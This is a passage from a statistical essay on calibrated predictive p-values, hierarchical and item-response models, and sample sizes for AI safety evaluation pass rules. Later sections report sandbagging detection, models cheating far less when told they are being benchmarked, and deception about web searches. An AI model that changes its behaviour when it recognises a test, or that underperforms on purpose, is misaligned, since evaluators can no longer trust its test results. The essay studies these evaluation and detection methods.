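where X is binomial with 50 runs and probability θ. Averaging this over the beta posterior is a one-dimensional integral, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly to many decimal places. Evaluators could therefore calibrate this check with tens of thousands of simulated data sets at little cost. Hierarchical models usually still require MCMC.

For statistical models that are slow to fit, *Approximation of Bayesian Predictive p-Values with Regression ABC* (Nott, Drovandi and colleagues, 2018) replaces the refits with a regression form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). In the simplest form of ABC, as *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) explains, analysts draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data from each, and check which simulated data resemble the real data. The regression version uses these simulations to estimate how the parameters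 depend on a few summaries of the data. Analysts can then reuse the stored simulations to approximate the posterior for every data set in the calibration, without running a new chain for each one.

Nott and colleagues argue that calibration does not require high accuracy, so a fast approximation is good enough. This is reasonable when the ppp values are widely spread and the cppp is far from the threshold. A systematic error also leaves the ranks valid if the analyst uses the same approximation for the real data. But if the ppp values cluster as tightly as in the normal example, even a small error that varies between data sets can hide the differences between the values.

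## How do safety evaluations decide what passes today?

Developers of frontier AI systems largely set their own pass rules in documents called safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. It usually contains thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company has to add safeguards or pause. Developers can comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

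*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's ideal framework, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measurable indicator of risk, sets a threshold for it, and specifies how effective the safeguards must be once the indicator reaches that threshold.

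Current frameworks are far from this ideal, with a median score of 18%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" let the company decide later. Some developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall everywhere at once. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

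Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest, at 34%. It defines AI Safety Levels, which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Luettgau and colleagues separately criticize these levels for focusing on point values at which an AI system crosses a critical threshold, without a principled rule for handling uncertain scores. Both criticisms can apply at once, because a company can describe a dangerous capability vaguely and also base its decision on test scores reported without any measure of uncertainty.

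### Scores close to a threshold

Most evaluation reports give only point estimates, according to Luettgau and colleagues. In their example, testers should be concerned about an AI system's capabilities if it answers more than 25% of a benchmark correctly. A score of 75% is clearly above that threshold, but few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. They argue that such decisions need probabilistic criteria, and suggest checking whether a 95% posterior interval includes the threshold.

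The simplest statistical model shows how this would change decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions, all with the same probability of success, and the prior for that probability is uniform. The posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 48% with 249 correct answers and 54% with 251. A rule that only checks whether the point estimate exceeds 25% would give these two results opposite verdicts, even though the evidence is almost identical.

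A probabilistic rule could instead pass the AI system only if there is less than a 5% probability that its true rate of correct answers exceeds 25%. The system would pass with at most 227 correct answers out of 1,000, or at most 17 out of 100. With less data, it must score further below 25% to pass. This matters for evaluations of agents, which often produce few results because, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

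Probabilities like these depend on the statistical model. Suppose the 1,000 answers are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the AI system always solves 20 of the tasks and never solves the other 80. If the analyst treats all the attempts as independent, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is about 1 in 10,000, and the system passes easily. If the analyst instead counts each task as one observation, the probability is about 14%, and the system fails the 5% rule.

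### Which success rate the threshold refers to

The right answer in this example depends on what evaluators want to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is an AI system's success rate on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its success rate on the larger population of similar questions that the benchmark represents.

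In the example, benchmark accuracy is almost certainly close to 20%, because repeated attempts at a task always give the same result. Generalized accuracy is much less certain, because the AI system might be able to solve 30 of another 100 tasks. A threshold for a dangerous capability normally concerns generalized accuracy, since real users will not restrict themselves to the benchmark's tasks.

Keller and colleagues estimated both quantities for 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, they recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI system's ability together with each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as draws from a shared distribution. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, describes what this adds to a simple average. The AI systems scored about 83% on both word problems about small tables and tasks about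 logical fallacies. On the tables, they tended to succeed or fail consistently on each question, and the questions differed more from one another. On the fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

Mixed models also give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, provided their assumptions hold. They need more assumptions than an average, but NIST notes that they provide some ways to check those assumptions, and these checks can reveal faults in the benchmark.

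HiBayES, a framework by Luettgau and colleagues, applies the same kind of statistical model in Bayesian form. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives a score of 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at roughly two thirds. A threshold of 70% would fall between these estimates. The difference comes mainly from giving the two domains equal weight, which an analyst could also do without a Bayesian model. Evaluators therefore have to justify the weights as well as the threshold.

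Luettgau and colleagues choose between statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each model would predict new data. Their beta-binomial model did better on 11,650 results from GAIA than both a binomial model and a simpler one that left out how much reasoning effort the AI systems used. WAIC only ranks the models, so one will come first even if they all fit badly. A posterior predictive check could show whether the top-ranked model fits well enough.

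*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up study that also uses the HiBayES software, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. According to the paper, hierarchical Bayesian models are still largely absent from AI evaluation practice.

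### A separate rate for every prompt

The average harm rate can be low even when one prompt almost always produces harm. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate a separate rate for each prompt in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, which extends a 2025 workshop paper led by Rachel Longjohn. Each rate has a beta prior and so a beta posterior, like the single harm rate in the earlier examples, and the rates are independent across prompts. Evaluators can draw a rate for each prompt from its posterior and compute any summary, such as the average rate, the lowest rate, or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen value. Repeating this many times gives a posterior distribution for the summary.

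On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused most requests more than 95% of the time. But there was a 0.9 posterior probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. In a single run on 27 questions from GAIA, a web-search agent had a success rate of 63%, while the posterior for its average rate centered on 54%. Its success rate was above 90% on only about six questions.

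Kher and colleagues justify the independence assumption by its simplicity and by the usefulness of their results. The body of the paper reports no predictive check of the fit. Such a check matters most for the worst case, which can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose that none of the 1,000 runs ends in harm in the evaluation with 20 prompt families and 50 runs of each. The posterior median for the highest family harm rate is 6.4% if each family has its own rate with a uniform prior, but 0.07% if all the families share one rate with a uniform prior. With a 1% limit on the worst family, the same AI system would fail under the first statistical model and pass under the second.

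Kher and colleagues also save runs by choosing each new prompt based on the results so far. This cut the runs needed by 43–44% on the two agent benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, it saved almost no runs at a threshold of 95%, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike. The posterior remains valid under this adaptive sampling, but a ppp also depends on how the replicated data are generated, so an analyst calibrating a check would have to simulate the adaptive choice of prompts in every artificial evaluation.

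### Item response models

Schools and psychologists have long used item response theory to compare people who answer different test questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 AI systems and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The probability that AI system m gives the desired response to item j is

σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

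Here θ_m is the AI system's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. On most of these benchmarks, "ability" means a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A single safety ability could not account for the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between AI systems, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but consider it well established only that there are at least two. AI systems that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise an average safety score by making its AI system refuse more requests of every kind, so a pass threshold on such an average has no clear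 meaning.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their statistical model mainly by comparing it with alternatives. Likelihood-ratio tests on all eight benchmarks rejected a simpler version in which every item separates AI systems equally well. Versions that allow for lucky guesses and careless slips rarely improved the fit. To judge the number of factors, they applied conventional cut-offs to two fit indices. The three-factor solution met one cut-off, but no solution met the other. The data contain only one response per item, generated with randomness set to zero, so the statistical model cannot reveal harmful answers that appear only once in many attempts.

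*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits the same kind of statistical model to six safety benchmarks. As evidence of fit, it reports that the estimated abilities rank AI systems almost exactly as the raw safety scores do, with correlations of at least 0.97, and that predicted scores for individual items are within about 0.04 of the observed ones on average. Both comparisons use the same responses the statistical model was fitted to, so close agreement is expected. Like the ppp for the total number of harmful runs, they could look good even if the statistical model were wrong in other ways.

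The weakness would matter if evaluators set thresholds on ability. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 AI systems scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues see this range as a finer way to distinguish among the safest systems. But these systems gave few unsafe responses, so their exact estimates depend strongly on the assumed curve.

### A cut-off with a known false-alarm rate

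Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use misfit to detect sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately changes its behavior because it recognizes a test. Their person-fit statistic measures how probable a system's whole pattern of responses is, given its estimated ability. A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a low value, even if its total score looks normal.

They computed the statistic for 171 AI systems under ordinary conditions and set the cut-off at the 10th percentile, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%. They call this rate "a policy choice", and an auditor who wants fewer false alarms can choose a lower one. With only 171 systems, the actual rate is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, and it applies only to systems like these.

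They then told AI systems they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. When the instruction covered only one category of harm or only prompts with a trigger phrase, the cut-off caught 57 of 61 runs. When it covered every item, the cut-off caught 11 of 31, because a uniformly cautious AI system looks like an ordinary system with higher ability. Comparing each system's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. All these systems were following a prompt, and one trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

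This procedure closely resembles a calibrated check. Both rank a measure of misfit within a reference distribution and set the cut-off from the desired false-alarm rate. The main difference is that this procedure takes its reference data from real AI systems, whereas double simulation generates them from the statistical model.

### Acceptance rules for predictive checks

Some researchers have set explicit rules for when a statistical model of AI behavior reproduces the data well enough. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied how people and AI systems reason about an opponent's beliefs. In one of their games, an employee repeatedly chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several statistical models of the players' strategies and chose the one that predicted best for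 each group of players. They then simulated choices from each chosen model and compared them with the real ones on how often players worked, how often they switched choices, and their average payoff.

The rule accepts a measure if more than 97.5% of the posterior predictive distribution of the difference between simulated and observed values lies within ±0.05. All three measures passed for the human players. For the six groups of AI players whose chosen model they tested, nine of the 18 results passed. These are some of the results:

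| Players and measure | Observed | Simulated mean (95% interval) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, switching | 0.455 | 0.479 (0.47–0.49) | Yes |
| GPT-5, working | 0.343 | 0.324 (0.32–0.33) | Yes |
| GPT-5, switching | 0.531 | 0.426 (0.42–0.44) | No |
| DeepSeek, working | 0.014 | 0.662 (0.58–0.74) | No |

This rule measures the size of the misfit, whereas a ppp measures how surprising the misfit is. In the first two rows, the observed value lies outside the 95% interval, so a ppp for that measure would be below 0.025 or above 0.975. The statistical model still passes under the rule because the error is small. The same is true of at least nine of the 12 accepted results, including those for human players.

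The equivalence rule is more cautious with small samples than an uncalibrated ppp, which tends to pass statistical models when data are scarce. Suppose an evaluation estimates a rate of 25%, and the statistical model predicts exactly that. The difference between the observed rate and a replicated one still varies by chance. With fewer than about 750 runs, less than 97.5% of its distribution lies within ±0.05, so the statistical model fails however good it is. But a tolerance of 0.05 is far too wide for rare harms. With enough runs, the rule would accept a statistical model that predicts a harm rate of 0.1% when the observed rate is 4%.

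Sohail and colleagues use the rule only to judge their statistical models. GPT-5's failure on switching means the chosen strategy model describes GPT-5 imperfectly. GPT-5 played this game about as well as the human players did.

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) checked a statistical model against fresh data. They asked three AI judges to accept or reject 30 research proposals, presented together in random order, and repeated this 200 times. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding therefore modeled each decision as depending on earlier ones. If AI judges label harmful runs in batches, the same effect could undermine the assumption that the labels are independent.

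After fitting the statistical model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches, simulated 500 data sets with the fitted parameters held fixed, and built 95% prediction intervals. The intervals covered 34 of 36 transition probabilities, such as the probability of accepting a proposal after rejecting the previous one. The new batches were not used in the fitting, so the statistical model could not have been tuned to match them. Li and Ding still call the result a diagnostic rather than a formal test of fit, because the intervals ignore uncertainty about the parameters. They do not set a number of misses at which the statistical model would fail.

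### Where a calibrated check could enter

None of these evaluations uses a posterior predictive p-value, calibrated or not, as a pass threshold for an AI system, so that use is still a proposal. Evaluators could use a calibrated check at two points in the process.

One use for calibrated posterior predictive p-values is to check the statistical model before evaluators trust its estimated harm rate. Evaluators would choose the discrepancy measures in advance, fit the model, and run the calibrated checks. They would calculate the probability that the harm rate exceeds the limit only if the checks pass. If a check failed, they would revise the model or inspect the data, and the failure would not count for or against the AI system. A safety framework could state this requirement next to the harm rate limit.

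In the example with 100 tasks, such a check would prevent a mistaken pass. The AI system solved each task either ten times or never, so the number of successes per task has a standard deviation of 4.0. If every attempt had the same 20% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. The ppp for this discrepancy is practically zero, a sign that the figure of 1 in 10,000 is unreliable. A beta-binomial model would be a better choice.

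The check would also help with the 20 prompt families that produced no harm. The statistical model with a separate uniform prior for each family would reproduce that result in only about one in a million simulations, so evaluators would have good reason to distrust its estimate of 6.4% for the worst family. The model with one shared rate has a ppp of 0.50 for the same discrepancy, but this only weakly supports its estimate of 0.07%, because evaluators cannot tell from data without any harmful runs whether harm clusters in particular families.

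Evaluators could also pass or fail an AI system based on its cppp alone, with 0.05 as the minimum to pass. The person-fit audit comes closest to this, since auditors use it to draw a conclusion about an AI system from how poorly the system fits a statistical model. But a low value in that audit only prompts an auditor to look at the system again, and a normal value does not certify that the system is safe.

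## What would passing a calibrated threshold show?

An evaluation would pass a cppp threshold of 0.05 if at least 5% of the simulated data sets had a ppp as low as the observed one. A pass means the data do not contradict the statistical model in the respect the discrepancy measures. It does not show that the statistical model is correct, and it puts no limit on the harm rate.

A pass should raise confidence in the statistical model more when the check has more power to detect wrong models. Suppose half of the statistical models that evaluators use are seriously wrong, and the calibrated check passes 95% of the correct ones. A statistical model that passes then has only a 58% chance of being correct if the check catches 30% of the wrong ones, but a 90% chance if it catches 90% of them.

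Even a correct statistical model can describe a dangerous AI system. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs end in harm, and the harmful runs are spread across 20 prompt families about as evenly as expected by chance, with 21 in the worst family. A statistical model with one shared harm rate fits these results well. The ppp for the largest family count is about 0.6 and stays far above 0.05 after calibration, so the AI system would pass despite causing harm in 30% of runs.

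The opposite error is also possible. The statistical model with a separate uniform prior for each family failed its check even though none of the 1,000 runs had ended in harm. Hjort and colleagues prefer to interpret a ppp as an assessment of the prior and the rest of the statistical model together, so a poor prior alone can produce a low value.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative claims that an AI system is safe enough. Reporting a cppp is a descriptive claim about the statistical model. A developer who cites a cppp as a reason to release an AI system is making a normative claim, which the number cannot support.

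### Less data makes passing easier

A check can reject a statistical model only if the data contain enough information to contradict it. Suppose testers draw prompt families at random from a large population and run the AI system once on each. The runs are then independent, and each has a probability of harm equal to the population average. For a given average, the results have the same distribution whether harm is spread evenly over the population or clusters in a few families, so no discrepancy can tell these cases apart, even after calibration.

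Clustering is easier to detect with more runs per family. Suppose that one of 20 families has a harm rate of 20% and the others have none. A simple check compares the largest number of harmful runs in any family with the largest numbers produced by assigning the same harmful labels to runs at random. Two randomly assigned labels land in the same family slightly less than 5% of the time, so two harmful runs in the affected family are enough to reject a shared harm rate at the 5% level.

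| Runs per family | Probability that the check rejects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | more than 99.9% |

A developer could therefore make a pass more likely by testing less. Requiring a low upper bound on the harm rate would instead encourage more testing. If runs are independent, the 95% upper bound is 14% after 20 runs without harm and 0.3% after 1,000.

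### Making an unacceptable harm rate the hypothesis

Evaluators could remove this incentive by reversing the test. They would start from the hypothesis that the harm rate is unacceptable, and pass the AI system only if the p-value was low enough to reject that hypothesis.

Suppose the limit is 1%. The statistical model gives all runs one harm rate θ, with a uniform prior between 1% and 100%, and the discrepancy is the number of clean runs, meaning runs without harm. If all n runs are clean, the ppp is the posterior probability that another n runs would be clean too. The posterior is proportional to (1 − θ)ⁿ above 1%, so

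ppp = ∫(1 − θ)²ⁿ dθ / ∫(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 0.99ⁿ(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

where both integrals run from 0.01 to 1. For 17 clean runs, the ppp is about 0.43, which does not look like evidence against the hypothesis.

Any harmful run would raise the ppp, so no other result of 17 runs gives a value as low. The cppp is therefore the prior predictive probability that all the runs are clean:

cppp = 0.99ⁿ/(n + 1).

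This is about 0.047 for 17 runs, so the AI system passes. But a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% would produce 17 clean runs 84% of the time.

The calibration has worked as intended, because it is meant to hold the false-alarm rate to 5% on average over the prior, not at each harm rate. The uniform prior puts 81% probability on harm rates above 20%, and AI systems that dangerous almost never complete 17 clean runs. They bring the average down to 4.7%, even though systems just above the limit usually pass. Half of the unacceptable systems that would pass under this prior have harm rates below about 5%.

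Changing the prior or the p-value changes how many clean runs the AI system needs:

| Rule for passing | Clean runs needed | Chance that a system with a 1% harm rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| cppp below 0.05, uniform prior from 1% to 100% | 17 | 84% |
| cppp below 0.05, prior spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 100% | 97 | 38% |
| Uncalibrated ppp below 0.05, uniform prior from 1% to 100% | 230 | 10% |
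| Ordinary p-value below 0.05 at a harm rate of exactly 1% | 299 | 5% |

With the uniform prior, calibration cuts the number of clean runs required to pass from 230 to 17. In the reversed design, ppp values cluster near one half, which makes passing harder instead of easier, and calibration removes this protection.

To guard against the boundary case of a 1% harm rate, evaluators need 299 clean runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Higher harm rates produce 299 clean runs even less often, so the chance of a wrong pass is at most 5% at every unacceptable rate. A prior that puts all its probability on 1% gives the same rule. Its ppp is an ordinary p-value, so the safe version of the reversed design does not need calibration by double simulation.

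Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also finds that a harm-rate limit of 1% requires 299 runs, and that a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. In red-team evaluations, testers try to provoke harmful output. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a limit of 0.1%.

Allowing no harmful runs also fails some acceptable AI systems. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1% would complete 299 runs without a harmful one only 74% of the time. If evaluators instead ran it 473 times and allowed one harmful run, it would pass 92% of the time, and a system with a true harm rate of 1% would still pass no more than 5% of the time.

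### Weighing the cost of a wrong decision

A 5% limit on wrong passes does not take into account how bad a wrong pass would be. Kaur derives a pass rule from that cost. The rule compares two hypotheses: an elevated harm rate p_u, and an acceptable rate p_s that is half as high in the main calculations. Evaluators start with prior odds O₀, the probability of the elevated rate divided by the probability of the acceptable one. After n clean runs, they multiply these odds by

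Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

The loss ratio L is the loss from deploying an unsafe AI system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Deploying has the lower expected loss when the updated odds O₀Λ are at most 1/L, so the clean runs must bring Λ down to 1/(L·O₀).

Suppose a wrong deployment is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Evaluators who initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely need 915 clean runs when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If they instead start with odds of 1 to 10 against the elevated rate of 1%, 458 are enough.

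By this measure, the 17 clean runs that were enough for a calibrated pass provide almost no evidence. They reduce the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by only 8%. Even 299 clean runs reduce those odds by a factor of 4.5.

The 915-run figure depends on treating 0.5% as the acceptable rate, and an AI system at exactly that rate would complete 915 clean runs only about 1% of the time. However, evaluators can apply the odds rule without requiring a clean record. Each harmful run doubles the odds of the elevated rate, and about 138 further clean runs offset that doubling. An AI system at 0.5% would need roughly 3,000 runs on average to bring the odds down to 1 in 100. If evaluators instead use a uniform prior over all harm rates and ask only whether the rate exceeds 1%, they need 459 clean runs at the same loss ratio.

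The rule requires evaluators to state their prior odds and the losses they assign to wrong decisions, but they still have to justify both. The sample sizes also assume that runs are approximately independent and that testers only sample prompts.

Better testing can greatly reduce the sample sizes needed. In an illustrative example from Kaur, a full campaign by skilled testers would provoke harm from 90% of unsafe AI systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, so three independent campaigns provide more evidence than 915 clean runs in the earlier calculation. But testers need to know both percentages, because a campaign that succeeds equally often against unsafe and acceptable systems provides no evidence. Estimating the first percentage requires a reference system known to be unsafe.

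### Checking the statistical model before using it

A two-step rule would use the calibrated check only to decide whether the statistical model is fit for use, and the harm limit to decide whether the AI system passes. The second step could use either the posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds the limit or an upper bound on the rate. Evaluators would publish the required standard, the statistical model, the discrepancy measures and the reference distribution before testing.

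A hierarchical model fitted with HiBayES could supply the posterior for the second step. If all runs share one harm rate, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 1% falls below 5% after 298 clean runs, almost the same number as in the ordinary calculation.

The first check is useful because the safety calculation can be badly wrong if its assumptions fail. Suppose 4 of 1,000 runs end in harm, all in one of the 20 families. Assuming one shared harm rate and a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 1% is about 3%, so the AI system would meet a 5% standard. But the ppp for the largest number of harmful runs in any family is about 0.0055, and the cppp is at most twice that, so the evaluation fails the first check.

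The failure is useful because the data provide much less information about new families than the shared-rate calculation implies. Harm appeared in one family out of 20, so if the families are a random sample, up to 22% of all families could be affected at the 95% confidence level. If 22% were affected and each had the observed harm rate of 8%, the overall rate would be about 1.7%, above the limit.

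Clustering also makes clean runs less informative. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 runs per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so evaluators would need about 1,000 runs to match 299 independent ones. Kaur calls this use of the correction a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model for a proper calculation.

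### When a weak check lets a bad statistical model through

The two-step rule is weakest when testers observe no harm. Suppose 5% of possible prompt families trigger harm in a fifth of runs and the rest never do, so the overall harm rate is 1%. Testers draw 20 families at random and run the AI system 50 times on each. There is a 36% chance that they draw no affected family and see no harm in all 1,000 runs. These runs show no sign of clustering, so the shared-rate model passes the first step. The second step then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate, so the AI system passes a limit of 0.5% even though its true rate is 1%.

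In the other 64% of evaluations, at least one affected family appears and the check almost always rejects the statistical model. Nearly every evaluation that passes the first step therefore underestimates the harm rate. The underestimate would exist without the check, but passing makes the model appear to fit well in these misleading evaluations.

The statistician Christian Hennig calls a related general problem the "goodness-of-fit paradox" in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). A statistical model that is correct at first usually no longer describes the data sets that remain after a check removes the unusual ones. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that this does no harm if the check is independent of the main question. Hennig accepts the argument but replies that few checks are exactly independent, so statisticians have to study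 the effect case by case.

When all runs share one harm rate, a check on how harmful labels are distributed over families is nearly independent of the total number of harmful labels, because the rate affects the distribution only through that total. Removing data sets with unusual clustering therefore hardly changes the accuracy of an upper bound based on the total. When harm clusters, the check and the total are no longer nearly independent, because the same affected families raise both the total and the largest family count.

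*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) reports mixed findings on procedures that check an assumption before choosing a method. Many studies advise against them. Michael Fay and Michael Proschan, for example, say that analysts should not use a normality test to choose between two common methods of comparing groups. But the review also describes work in which the assumption holds for some data sets and fails for others. Under certain conditions, a combined procedure then has more power than either method alone. These studies concern classical tests, so they do not settle how well a cppp would work as the first step.

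Cademartori argues that whether a statistical model is acceptable often depends on how difficult its tests were, and that one checked only superficially is often untrustworthy. He also points out that repeatedly repairing a statistical model that fails is risky, because repairs usually add parameters, which tend to make the ppp cluster more tightly and the statistical model harder to reject. Calibration restores the false-alarm rate, but not necessarily the power.

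Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the power of each check as well as its threshold. They might require at least a 90% chance of detecting harm that occurs in only one of 20 families, at a rate of 20%. In the earlier table, 20 runs per family would meet this requirement, though 10 would not. Evaluators also need to sample enough families, because more runs of the same 20 cannot reveal harm in families outside the sample. If 5% of families are affected, a random sample needs 59 families to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

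If evaluators want to bound only the average harm rate, they can instead run the AI system once on each of 299 randomly drawn families. No check could then detect clustering, but clustering would not invalidate the upper bound, because the results would be independent. Evaluators would still learn almost nothing about the worst family from this bound.

### Behavior outside the test

Every calculation so far concerns the harm rate under test conditions. An AI system that recognizes tests could cause harm in 0.1% of test runs and 5% of real uses. Its test results would have the same distribution as those of a system with a rate of 0.1% everywhere, so no discrepancy, calibration or upper bound computed from them could distinguish the two. Kaur likewise points out that when test prompts differ from real ones, a clean test does not limit the harm rate in deployment without an assumption linking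 the two.

Evaluators have reason to question that assumption for current AI systems. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The cheating rate was 34% with the original prompt and 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and covered one environment. Even so, a simple statistical model could fit each set of results well, and evaluators could not learn about the 34% rate from a good fit to the 7% results.

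AI systems can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six systems made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling them that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling them what it tested shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that real behavior is worse.

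Evidence for a link between test and deployment has to come from outside the test data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer AI system write the next reply, and used the replies to predict how often each kind of misbehavior would occur after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for one form of deception about web searches. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

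Real conversations also give AI systems fewer clues that they are in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to that for real conversations. Simulating deployment is still poorly suited to very rare harms, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

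## Are calibrated values comparable across AI systems, priors and checks?

A cppp of 0.40 in one evaluation and 0.08 in another seems to suggest that the first statistical model fits better. Hjort and colleagues present such comparisons as a main benefit of calibration. They call the uniform distribution a "canonical scale of surprise" and write that values on it can "soundly be compared across" combinations of prior and statistical model.

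Hjort and colleagues see no conceptual difficulty in comparing calibrated ppp values, even between very different statistical models. Suppose one analyst assumes that the data are normal, and another uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions of any shape. Both measure misfit by the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the model's. Before calibration, the ppp for the Dirichlet process approaches one half as data accumulate, while the ppp for the normal distribution approaches zero unless the data really are normal.

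Calibration gives every analyst the same false-alarm rate. At a cut-off of 0.05, each rejects a correct statistical model 5% of the time, on average over the reference distribution. But calibration does not give them equal power to reject wrong models. A Dirichlet process can adapt to almost any shape, so a high cppp for it rules out much less than a high cppp for the normal distribution.

When two statistical models are both correct, the order of their calibrated values is due to chance. Two independent uniform values differ by a third on average, and by 0.32 or more, the gap between 0.40 and 0.08, 46% of the time. A difference that chance could easily produce can also put two values on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose two evaluations, both using normally distributed statistics, give 0.04 and 0.20, so the first fails at a threshold of 0.05 and the second passes. The statistics are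 2.05 and 1.28 standard errors from their expected values, a gap of 0.77, and chance alone would make two independent statistics differ by at least that much 58% of the time.

### Comparing AI systems

Calibrated values depend on sample size even when the misfit is the same. Suppose a statistical model fixes an AI system's harm rate at exactly 10% of runs, and testers observe harm in 13%. Under the model, the harm label of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the gap of 0.03 is 0.1 standard deviations. The p-value is about 0.32 with 100 runs and 0.002 with 1,000. To get 0.002 from 100 runs, testers would need a gap about three times as large.

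This example fixes the harm rate, like an extremely sharp prior. A wider prior weakens the effect of sample size. The table applies the exact formula for the normal mean to a sample mean 0.1 standard deviations from the prior mean. Prior widths are in the same units.

| Prior standard deviation | cppp with 100 runs | cppp with 1,000 runs | cppp with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
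| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the prior allows for gaps of a whole standard deviation or more, so a gap of 0.1 is unremarkable however precisely testers measure it. More data will lower the cppp substantially only if the prior is narrow or the discrepancy measures a fault that no parameter value can explain, such as clustering of harm when the model assumes a single shared harm rate.

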